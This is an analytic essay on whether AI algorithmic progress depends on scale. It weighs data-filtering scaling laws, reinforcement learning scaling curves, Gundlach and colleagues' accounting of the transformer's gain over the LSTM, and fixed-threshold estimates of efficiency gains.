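If a filter keeps only the best tenth of a dataset, a short training run ends before using all of the filtered text, but a long run has to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition. At some point, fresh text of lower quality becomes more useful than another pass through the filtered text.

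*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) demonstrated this with models that match images to captions. It compared training on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on the roughly 10 percent kept by a popular filter. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate on average across 18 tasks. After more than 450 million, the model trained on unfiltered data was better. By then the filtered run had gone through its data about 35 times, and the unfiltered run fewer than four times.

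In their formula, an example's usefulness decays exponentially with the number of times the model has seen it. They fit the formula to separate slices of the data and found that, after about four passes, the best 10 percent became less useful than the slice between the top 30 and 40 percent. Longer training therefore worked best with a looser filter.

That experiment kept the model size fixed, so more compute meant only more training examples. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, varied both model size and training length. They trained language models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. On a sample of 670 million tokens, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it.

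The raw text gave the worst results of all six datasets at small compute budgets and the best at large ones. It came out best only with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough training. The result is strong because the team measured loss on three cleaner collections of text, which should have favored the filtered data.

Adding web documents whose words had been shuffled made the model with 15 million parameters worse, but it eventually improved the model with 330 million, after about 11 billion tokens of training. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together, and a larger model can apparently learn this without getting worse at normal sentences.

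Mohri and colleagues illustrate the role of capacity with a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks. If its rank, roughly the number of separate patterns it can store, is at least the number of tasks, learning a useless task doesn't interfere with the others. If the rank is lower, a useless task leaves less room for the rest. This example explains why poor text might become harmless, but not why it would help. It also doesn't cover false text. The team expects a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads this often enough.

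The CEG of filtering over raw text starts above 1 and falls below 1 as compute grows. It is zero at any loss that training can reach on raw text but not on the filtered dataset, regardless of the number of passes.

The compute needed for raw text to overtake filtered text depends on how much raw text there is. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb, which kept 13 percent, after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens. With a sample of 10 billion tokens, 15 times larger, it took about ten passes and so roughly 150 times as much compute. Larger models need fewer passes for raw text to overtake filtered text.

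Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl and put the crossing near 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, so filtering should still help today. But the extrapolation is very long, since the full archive is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample. Their two extrapolation methods agree closely, but both use the same crossing points from small runs, so the agreement is little evidence that the trend continues.

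### Does the best filter change before data runs out?

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) found evidence that filtering can lose value even where good text remains plentiful, which suggests that repetition is not the only problem. They ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained more than 500 models, with budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP for the main comparisons. Training on the top-ranked 10 percent gave a gain of 4.7× over training on the whole collection, which was already lightly filtered.

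The best share of the data to keep rose with compute, from the top 3 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30 percent at 10²³. Repeated passes over the same data can't explain this shift. One of the two collections holds 24 trillion tokens, so its top 3 percent is 720 billion, and a run of 10²³ FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter uses only about 580 billion. However, the collection has many near-duplicate pages, which might have a similar effect to repeated passes.

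If this is right, a filter chosen at small scale loses value in larger runs, but a developer who loosens it as compute grows would keep more of the gain. The gain also depends heavily on the benchmark. It was 10.4× on ARC-Easy but only 1.8× on WinoGrande.

Saada and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, ran similar tests with a different kind of filter and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect that the trend Mizrahi and colleagues found comes from extrapolation. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that larger models do best with somewhat more repetitions of high-quality text, so a small clean dataset would stay useful through more repetitions than experiments on small models suggest. There is good evidence that filtering loses value when text is scarce, but much weaker evidence that it does so when text is plentiful.

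### Pruning that steepens the curve

Data selection could also become more valuable with scale. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) observes that error usually falls as a slow power law in the amount of data, which suggests that most additional examples repeat what the model has already learned. Removing redundant examples should make each remaining one more informative.

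One analysis of data pruning used a perceptron, a very simple classifier that learns to separate two groups of points. If a fixed fraction of the hardest examples is kept, meaning those nearest the boundary between the groups, the error falls quickly at first but then settles into a power law with the same exponent as without pruning. The fast decline continues only if the fraction kept shrinks as the original dataset grows. In theory, the error then falls at least exponentially with the size of the pruned dataset.

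Training on only the hard examples requires an accurate way to identify them. In the theory, a rough preliminary classifier ranks the examples by difficulty. If its boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the true one, cutting a large dataset to less than 24 percent of its original size brings no further benefit. With a tilt of 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent.

The team also found declines faster than a power law in image classifiers. But on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, only a few of the ranking methods they tested matched the full dataset's performance with substantially less data, and those still needed about 80 percent of the images. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that rank examples by score generally fail when they keep 30 percent or less of the data, and so cannot beat the power law.

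Sorscher and colleagues recommend stricter data selection as the pool of examples grows, since a developer can then discard more of it. Mohri and colleagues recommend looser selection as compute grows, which is compatible because their pool stays the same size while training uses more of it. Which case applies to language models depends on whether useful text grows faster than training budgets, and raw web text probably does not.

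Sorscher and colleagues discard easy examples from clean, labeled datasets, while web filters discard pages that look like junk. Sorscher and colleagues' curves also show error against dataset size, not compute, and nobody has shown the same steepening in the pretraining of a large language model. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho does allow that better data could change the slope of the scaling curve. Ho thinks that better data plausibly drives much of the measured progress, but that scale-dependent innovations also play an important role.

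### Reinforcement learning needs some success

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks which are correct. A common method compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

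With 16 attempts per problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, where p is the model's chance of success on a single attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | Problems with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

In reinforcement learning, a weak model spends most of its compute on attempts from which it learns nothing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives this as one reason to suspect that reinforcement learning works badly or not at all below some scale. Ho similarly thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2.

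The threshold need not be a fixed amount of compute, however, because easier problems and pretraining on worked solutions both raise the chance of success. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier project in which a long run of reinforcement learning brought a model with only 1.5 billion parameters up to the level of larger models on some benchmarks. Strong models need harder problems, because when a model solves a problem on every attempt, no answer is above average.

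### Speed, slope and ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia chips to measure how different training methods scale. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the score was its success rate on 1,000 problems held out from training. They fitted this curve to the score R at compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

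R₀ is the starting score and A the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run on this model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

They combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL, then varied it:

| Version of ScaleRL | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
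|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, answers up to 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 answers instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches both slow the model's early progress but raise its ceiling, so someone who compared them with the standard version in a short run would reject both. Their compute-equivalent gain is below 1 at first and above 1 later. It is infinite for any score above 0.610, which the standard version never reaches. The difference in ceilings exceeds the 0.02 margin that the team estimated from three repeated runs.

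Other choices change the slope. DAPO and CISPO are two rules for limiting how far a batch of answers can change the model. In ScaleRL they reached similar ceilings, but the fitted B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. If the ceilings and starting scores are equal, the gain from switching to CISPO grows as C^(1 − 1.77/2.01), or about 1.3-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. That figure is rough, because the fitted B for the longest run ranged from 1.56 to 1.70 depending on which part of the run was fitted. A difference of 0.24 between two methods is therefore suggestive at best.

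The effect of a choice also depends on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 on an earlier version of the recipe. In the full recipe, it made little difference for the same model, though it still helped the larger one. CISPO likewise had a much higher ceiling than DAPO on the earlier version. Any division of reinforcement learning methods into those that change the speed and those that change the ceiling therefore holds only for a given recipe.

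### What nobody has measured

Almost all of these curves vary reinforcement learning compute while the pretrained model stays the same. They show that some methods gain value in longer runs, but not how the value of reinforcement learning itself changes with pretraining compute.

The closest evidence is the comparison with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model that exceeded the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. But the two models differ in design as well as size, and the one-sixth figure excludes pretraining compute. Scout's higher final score also doesn't show that reinforcement learning added more, because Scout may have started from a higher score.

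A proper test would apply the same reinforcement learning recipe to models from one family that were pretrained with very different amounts of compute, then estimate how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement. Khatri and colleagues name scaling laws that cover pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning data as the next step. Forethought knows of no work that cleanly expresses the gain from this kind of training as a function of compute.

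Such a test would be hard to design. The result would depend on all of the model's earlier training, including its pretraining text, and on how performance is scored. Khatri and colleagues mainly measured success on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, but much of the practical value of reinforcement learning probably comes from improvement on different tasks. Forethought points out that there is no agreed way to measure this. Developers also publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining for anyone to estimate a reliable trend from released models.

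## How much of measured progress comes from scale-dependent innovations?

Gundlach and colleagues combined their measurements with estimates from the literature to account for the algorithmic progress in language models between 2012 and 2023. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In small models, the innovations of this period together give a gain of less than 100×.
2. The historical estimate by Ho and colleagues is 22,000×.
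3. Two gains grow with compute: the transformer's gain over the LSTM, and the gain from dividing compute better between model size and text. At the budgets of 2023 they are large enough to make up most of the difference.
4. So most of the measured progress came from two innovations and the growth in compute, and not from a steady stream of new methods.

The small-scale total in the first version of the paper is 60×. It is the product of the measured 6.28× gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer and rough estimates from the literature: 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The revised version's measured gain is 7.9×, which would raise the total to 76×.

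For large models, the revised version takes a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute frontier in 2023, and multiplies three gains:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Moving from an LSTM to a transformer whose developer follows the Kaplan rule gives a 352× gain. Switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule gives another 3.7×. Innovations with the same gain at every scale add a factor of 2.6×, roughly the product of the 1.33× for the four changes to the transformer and the 2× assumed for mixture of experts. Multiplying the three factors gives a total of about 3,400×, which is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×.

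### Shares of a product

Gains from different innovations multiply rather than add, so we can measure each innovation's share of the total by counting doublings. If one innovation gives a 2× gain and another gives 8×, the total is 16×, or four doublings. The first innovation supplied one of the four and the second supplied three, so their log shares are 25% and 75%.

| Step | Gain | Doublings | Log share |
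|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer under the Kaplan rule | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Innovations with a constant gain | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations together account for 88 percent of the total gain on a log scale. In the first version, the gains were 725×, 3.7× and 2.6×, for a total of 6,930× and a share of 89 percent. That version also gives a share of 91 percent for the projected 2025 frontier, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, where the total is 21,400×. This total is close to the 22,000× figure but does not explain it, because the 22,000× covers a period that ended two years earlier.

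Gundlach and colleagues derived the 352× indirectly. They first extrapolated the gain over the LSTM for transformers with enough training text, which comes to 1,309×, and then divided it by the gain from better allocation. The total therefore doesn't depend on how much the Chinchilla rule saved. If it saved only 2.3×, as the refitted constants suggest, the 352× rises to about 570× and the total stays at 3,360×. The Kaplan rule was a temporary mistake. Over the whole period, correcting it added nothing to the gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer, so the claim about two innovations is really a claim about the transformer.

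Only part of the 88 percent depends on growing compute. Even in tiny models, the historical transformer was already about six times more efficient than the LSTM. The remaining factor of 220 in the 1,309× gain appears only as compute grows, and it accounts for 66 percent of total progress on a log scale.

### How far the curves reach

The transformer experiments stayed below about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the sum extends the transformer's curve by more than four orders of magnitude. With a gain of 1,309×, an LSTM would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the transformer, so the sum also extends the LSTM's curve to nearly nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiment.

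An appendix to the revised version tests how much the exponents matter. Changing the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent puts the total anywhere between 485× and 35,860×. Anchoring the curves another way widens the range to between 17× and 2.16 million×.

The published fits come close to reproducing both ranges. Tilting the LSTM's line around its loss at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the fitted data begin, gives the narrower range. Keeping the constant A and changing only the exponent gives the wider range, because this tilts the line around a budget of 1 FLOP. The resulting lines miss the data, with losses of about 4.5 and 6.2 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 5.3 in the original fit. If this reconstruction is right, the wider range includes curves that the experiments already rule out, and the narrower range is the fairer measure of uncertainty.

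Even so, a small difference in loss can move the total across the narrower range. Raising the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to about 0.074 divides the total by seven but lowers the largest LSTM's loss by only about 0.02. Chance alone can make two runs of the same model differ by that much. Fitting many points at once averages out some of this variation, but it can't remove a tuning error that grows with model size.

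The assumption that the LSTM and the transformer share an irreducible loss matters even more. If the LSTM's loss levels off at 2.67, which is also consistent with the data, an LSTM would need vastly more compute to match the historical transformer's loss of 2.71 at the 2023 frontier, making the gain astronomically large.

The experiments support the view that the transformer's gain rises with scale over the range they cover, but they are much too small to show conclusively how large the gain is at the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the result as conclusive evidence that algorithmic progress has favored large scales.

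### What the share leaves out

The log share varies far less than the total. It is 85 percent if the total is 485× and 91 percent if the total is 35,860×. Everything else in the sum comes to only 2.6×, so the transformer makes up most of it under almost any plausible exponent. The share depends much more on which innovations the sum includes.

Better datasets and tokenizers count toward the small-scale total but not the large-scale one. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, and they left out tokenizers because the evidence was too uncertain. They cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, though the researchers who ran it claimed 10× for their own new dataset. The next table shows how the revised sum changes under different choices.

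| Change to the sum | Total | Log share of the two scale-dependent innovations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,360× | 88% |
| 2.7× (from individual training curves) instead of 1.33× for the four changes to the transformer | 6,800× | 81% |
| Datasets added at 3× and tokenizers at 1.6× | 16,000× | 74% |
| Datasets added at 10× | 34,000× | 69% |

The transformer remains important under each of these changes, but they leave room for a good deal of other progress. They also show that choosing among defensible figures can easily bring the sum close to 22,000× or past it.

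### A very wide target

At one doubling every eight months, progress reaches 22,000× in about 9.6 years and 93,000× over the full eleven years from 2012 to 2023. The revised sum falls short of the 93,000× figure by a factor of 28, compared with 6.5 for the 22,000× figure.

This matters less than it seems to, because the estimate is so uncertain. Ho and colleagues' interval of 5 to 14 months per doubling allows anything from about 690× to 88 million× over eleven years. The sum of 3,360× corresponds to a doubling every 11 months, well inside the interval, so strictly speaking there is no gap to explain. But an interval this wide is a weak test. Even the total from holding the LSTM's compute fixed, about 600×, falls only just below it.

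The small-scale total of 76× corresponds to a doubling every 21 months, which is outside the interval. This is some evidence that small experiments miss part of the historical progress. It barely supports attributing the missing part to the transformer's growing advantage, because several other explanations would also bring the total into range.

### Can historical records decide?

Suppose the transformer is N times more efficient than the LSTM at 2018 compute budgets and 10N times more efficient at 2025 compute budgets, and that developers switch to it in 2018 and then only scale it up. Steve Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Ho and colleagues' method would show a further tenfold algorithmic gain, even though nobody improved an algorithm after the switch. Byrnes concludes that the eight-month figure is mostly an artifact of the method. A commenter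 on the post objected that the historical data include models of different sizes from many dates, which should in principle let the method separate the effect of compute from that of time.

This is a good objection. Ho and colleagues' formula accounts for each model's size and amount of training text, so when two transformers from the same year differ in compute, it attributes the difference in loss to compute. It can attribute some of the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs to the date only because it uses the same exponents for both.

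A simplified calculation suggests that scale-dependent gains add little to the progress the formula attributes to the date. Suppose the fitted compute exponent is 0.078, midway between the LSTM's 0.067 and the transformer's 0.089, and compute grows 4.2-fold a year. The transformer's reducible loss then falls 1.6 percent a year faster than the formula predicts from compute, which looks like an efficiency gain of 22 percent a year. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM actually grows by 60 percent a year in this example. For the LSTMs of earlier years, the error goes the other way. The formula also attributes to the date the one-time jump when developers switched designs, but it is hard to see how these effects could add up to the 2.83-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated.

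Ho and colleagues tried versions of the formula in which the exponents could vary. They judged each version by how well it predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The table gives the lowest error for each.

| Steady progress with time? | Exponents | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Same for all models (the preferred formula) | 0.049 |
| Yes | Different for transformers | 0.050 |
| Yes | Changing over time | 0.049 |
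| No | Same for all models | 0.063 |
| No | Different for transformers | 0.064 |
| No | Changing over time | 0.063 |

Letting the exponents vary makes almost no difference, so we can't confirm or rule out a steeper curve for transformers from these records. Removing steady progress makes the predictions clearly worse, and giving transformers a separate exponent doesn't improve them. This is evidence against explaining the whole record by the transformer's slope, but it isn't decisive, because the version with separate exponents has no separate constants and so forces the two designs to have the same loss at the smallest size.

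The test for exponents that change over time may have been nearly unable to detect them. In the formula as printed, the exponent changes with the logarithm of the year, which rises only from 7.607 in 2012 to 7.612 in 2023. The fitted rates were at most about 0.01, which would change the exponent by only 0.00005 over that period. If the formula instead counts years from the start of the data, the same rate changes the exponent by about 0.02, which is not negligible for exponents of 0.04 to 0.07. Either way, the small fitted rates only weakly support Ho and colleagues' view that changing exponents contributed little.

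Their direct estimate of the transformer's gain is harder to reconcile with the large sum. They compared 103 transformers with 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, and found that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by 4.6 percent. This gives a gain of 6.6× at 10²² FLOP, with an interval of 3.2× to 28×, and 7.2× at 10²⁵ FLOP. They put the log share at around 20 percent of all progress in the period. (The 60× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to this study is really Hernandez and Brown's figure for translation, which Ho and colleagues quote.)

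About 80 percent of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over that range, the gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate rises from about 43× to about 1,200×. Some of the discrepancy comes from the baseline, because the older models in the records include better recurrent networks than a plain one-layer LSTM. Ho and colleagues also did not control for how much text each model could use, and their formula assumes that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so they could not have detected a gain that grows with scale. Even so, their average would probably be higher if the gain were in the hundreds for many of their models.

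The estimate for non-transformers alone is too uncertain to show whether progress was fast without the transformer. The central estimate was a doubling every 8.8 months, almost the same as for all models, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the data are consistent with no progress at all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also had too little data to test for scale dependence, because there were too few starting models with compute budgets several orders of magnitude apart.

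### Better methods and bigger budgets

Developers choose their budgets, and this creates another problem for historical estimates. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues' formula gives all developers in a given year equally good methods. If the amount of text D is the only limit on the loss, a more realistic version is

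ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β_year · (years elapsed) − β · ε

ε measures how much better or worse a developer's methods are than that year's trend. The rate of progress is β_year / β. Since the records do not contain ε, the estimated effect of D may include the effect of ε.

If better-funded developers use more text and also have better methods, the fit attributes some of the benefit of better methods to the additional text. This makes β too large and the estimated rate of progress too low. The opposite happens if developers with better methods see less need to scale up.

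Whitfill simulated a positive and a negative correlation between methods and amount of text, using the real dates and dataset sizes. When the true rate was 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent with a correlation of 0.5 and 93 percent with a correlation of −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much methods are assumed to vary.

Methods seem to vary a lot. According to a commenter on Byrnes's post, DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed roughly a tenth of the compute that two families of public models from 2023 needed to reach the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. A formula based on dates alone would predict that the later models were more efficient. Byrnes suspects the difference came from Gopher's training data, which included about 20 times as much text from books.

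Whitfill makes a first guess at the size of the bias by comparing exponents. Experiments with fixed methods give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from the records. If bias explained the whole difference, the true rate of progress would be nine times slower, which would reduce a gain of 22,000× to about 3×. That is less than the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM even in tiny models, so bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Whitfill notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues point to the range of compute in their data, over which scaling laws with quite different exponents look similar.

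Scale dependence may lead to underestimates of historical progress, rather than the overestimates Byrnes describes. When a method gives a larger gain in larger runs, models trained with more compute also tend to be more efficient than others of the same year. Whitfill's result implies that a fit that ignores this correlation will tend to underestimate progress.

### Data as the rival explanation

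Beren Millidge argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, material written by paid experts and synthetic text produced by other models. Much of this data is aimed at the tasks on which they test their models. Epoch AI's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the source of Anson Ho's estimate of 10× a year, describes the point about synthetic text as the most persuasive. It mentions DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

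Byrnes accepts that data matters for benchmarks but doubts that it explains the eight-month figure. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia, and Byrnes expects better training data to reduce that loss only slightly.

An example in Ho and colleagues' appendix suggests that training on text similar to the test text can greatly reduce a model's loss. When researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training text of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, keeping the total amount of text fixed, its loss on Wikipedia articles fell from 2.11 to 1.72. The same improvement would have taken about 60 times as much compute if loss falls roughly as the twentieth root of compute, as Ho and colleagues estimate. They believe that this kind of change affected only a few models in their data. If it affected more, some of the measured progress came from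 training text becoming more like the test text.

Their fit attributes most of the progress to more efficient use of data and little to more efficient use of parameters. Ho's newsletter calls this weak evidence for Millidge's view, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

Byrnes's own breakdown has room for both explanations. It credits the core learning algorithm with the transformer, the correction of the Kaplan rule and perhaps another 10× since 2018. The rest goes to methods for handling long texts, engineering for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reasoning training that are hard to express as efficiency. To check this, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small public project that matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 had cost about $43,000, or 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests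 that the factors might be

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600

Byrnes chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that the breakdown is possible. The comparison is still informative because both models are transformers of modest size with the same score, so neither the switch from the LSTM nor the growth of the transformer's advantage with compute can have contributed to the saving. If Byrnes's guesses are about right, better algorithms and data alone made training 40 times more efficient in seven years, doubling efficiency every 16 months.

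The commenter who brought up Gopher also objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than 40 innovations, and listed many that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot use. A co-author replied that these innovations, such as Muon and newer forms of attention, fall outside the period the paper covers, which ends in mid-2023. That is a fair answer for the historical sum, but it also means that the 88 percent figure doesn't cover progress since then.

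Ho doubts that either data or scale dependence fully accounts for the numbers. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a broadly similar model released six years earlier. Scale dependence could help explain such a figure while compute keeps growing, but Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before the February 2026 newsletter without much growth in training compute. At a constant compute budget, better data can bring further gains but a fixed set of scale-dependent methods can't, so Ho thinks data more likely caused the recent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues' sum concerns pretraining loss up to 2023, so their explanation could be right for that period and Ho's for the later one.

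## Does the measured rate change with the performance level chosen?

The most direct way to get a rate of progress from historical records is to hold performance fixed. One picks a score and finds the first model that reached it, then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models on a chart of training compute (on a logarithmic scale) against release date shows how fast the compute needed for that score has fallen. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It gives each score its own rate, whereas the main formula of Ho and colleagues has one rate for all levels of performance.

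If gains grow with compute, the rates measured at different performance levels should differ, because a harder level takes more compute to reach. For example, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. If these gains are spread evenly over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, they equal a doubling every 44 months and every 27 months, respectively. But rates can differ between levels for many other reasons, so a difference alone is weak evidence of scale dependence.

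### Two levels of image recognition

Hernandez and Brown worried in 2020 that their rate would depend heavily on the level they had chosen. That level was AlexNet's: on 79.1 percent of ImageNet photographs, the right label is among the network's five best guesses. They therefore made a second, rougher comparison at 92.9 percent, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015. The compute needed for this level had fallen tenfold in about four years. They reported doubling times of 16 months for the AlexNet level and 17 months for the ResNet-50 level, and were surprised that the two were so close. (Dividing each period by its number of doublings gives about 15 and 14 months, which are just as close.)

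This agreement is weaker evidence because the two rates cover different years and different innovations. A better test would compare the same two networks at both levels, and the published figures allow a crude version. EfficientNet, the most efficient network in the study, needed a tenth of ResNet-50's compute to reach the higher level. At the AlexNet level, EfficientNet was 44 times as efficient as AlexNet. The record at that level was 4.3 times AlexNet's efficiency when ResNet-50 came out, and ResNet-50 never held the record, so it was at most 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. EfficientNet's gain over ResNet-50 was therefore at least 10× at the lower level too, so this comparison gives no sign that the gain grows with the performance level.

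But ResNet-50 is too large for the lower performance level. Hernandez and Brown made it 2.1 times as efficient at that level by shrinking it. EfficientNet's minimum gain over a ResNet of a more suitable size is only about 5× at that level, so the gain may have grown with the performance level.

Small changes in the accuracy threshold can also change the multiplier a lot. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the data but had already reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Extra compute late in training adds almost no accuracy, so setting the threshold at an old model's final score includes a lot of compute that barely improved that model, which raises the measured gain.

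The newer networks had a similar problem. Many of them reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass, when their schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. A smoother schedule often made them 2 to 4 times as efficient at reaching that accuracy but hardly changed their final accuracy.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image recognition, makes a general criticism of measuring progress against a fixed performance threshold. Better algorithms seem to matter little if the threshold is easy, because old models soon reach it as compute grows, but they seem to explain nearly everything if old models could hardly reach it. Epoch AI says the choice of threshold can change the estimated pace about tenfold. But its charts of progress at different levels come from a fitted formula, and it warns that they may extrapolate beyond the range in which the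 formula is valid.

### Game-playing and simulated robots

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, applied the fixed-threshold method to reinforcement learning. Dorner counted samples (steps of experience in a simulated world) instead of compute, and read from published training curves how many each algorithm needed to reach a given score. The table shows how many months sample efficiency took to double.

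| Task | Lower and higher level | Doubling time at the lower level | Doubling time at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 and 3,000 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| Ant | 1,000 and 3,000 | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,000 and 3,000 | 14.6 | 10.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,000 and 6,000 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid | 2,000 and 6,000 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Cheetah Run, from images | 400 and 800 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Walker Walk, from images | 400 and 800 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
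| Finger Spin, from images | 400 and 800 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Ball in Cup Catch, from images | 400 and 800 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 57 Atari games | DQN's and C51's scores | 10.8 | 17.8 |

The measured rate varies with the performance level chosen, but not in a consistent direction. Progress was faster at the higher score in each of the first five tasks, in which a simulated body learns to move using exact data on its own position. In the tasks that use images, the level made little difference, except in Cheetah Run, where progress was much slower at the higher score. On Atari, progress was also slower at the level of C51, a 2017 algorithm, than at the level of the older DQN.

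Some of these differences depend on how one fits the line. Dorner's main method adds a data point for the current record at every new publication, including those that didn't improve on it. If one fits only the improvements, the difference for Humanoid reverses, while the difference for Hopper remains. For C51's level on Atari, the doubling time ranges from 1.2 to 42.6 months depending on the method. The record at that level changed only once in three years, so the result depends mostly on whether the fit counts the long period without improvement.

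Algorithms first reach harder levels at later dates, so the two columns also cover different years. Some of the progress also came from tuning. Rainbow, an Atari algorithm from 2017, later became more than ten times as sample-efficient in short training runs because researchers changed its settings, which its developers had chosen for high final scores rather than quick learning. The main change was to update the network more often for each sample, which in one case took 32 times as much compute per sample. An algorithm tuned this way could easily need more total compute to reach the same performance, even though it needs fewer samples.

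### Twelve thresholds for language models

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the method to language models released from 2023 to 2025. Catch-up progress is how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line for every fifth point on the index. The last column shows how much the rate changes when any single model on the line is left out.

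| Score | Yearly fall in compute | Models on the line | Period | Range with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 70× | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 9× | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 50× to 320× |
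| 30 | 17× | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | January to September 2025 | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 16× | 6 | January to September 2025 | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | February to September 2025 | 3,300× to 210,000× |
| 50 | 2× | 2 | August to September 2025 | – |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | August to September 2025 | – |
| 60 | 6× | 2 | August to September 2025 | – |

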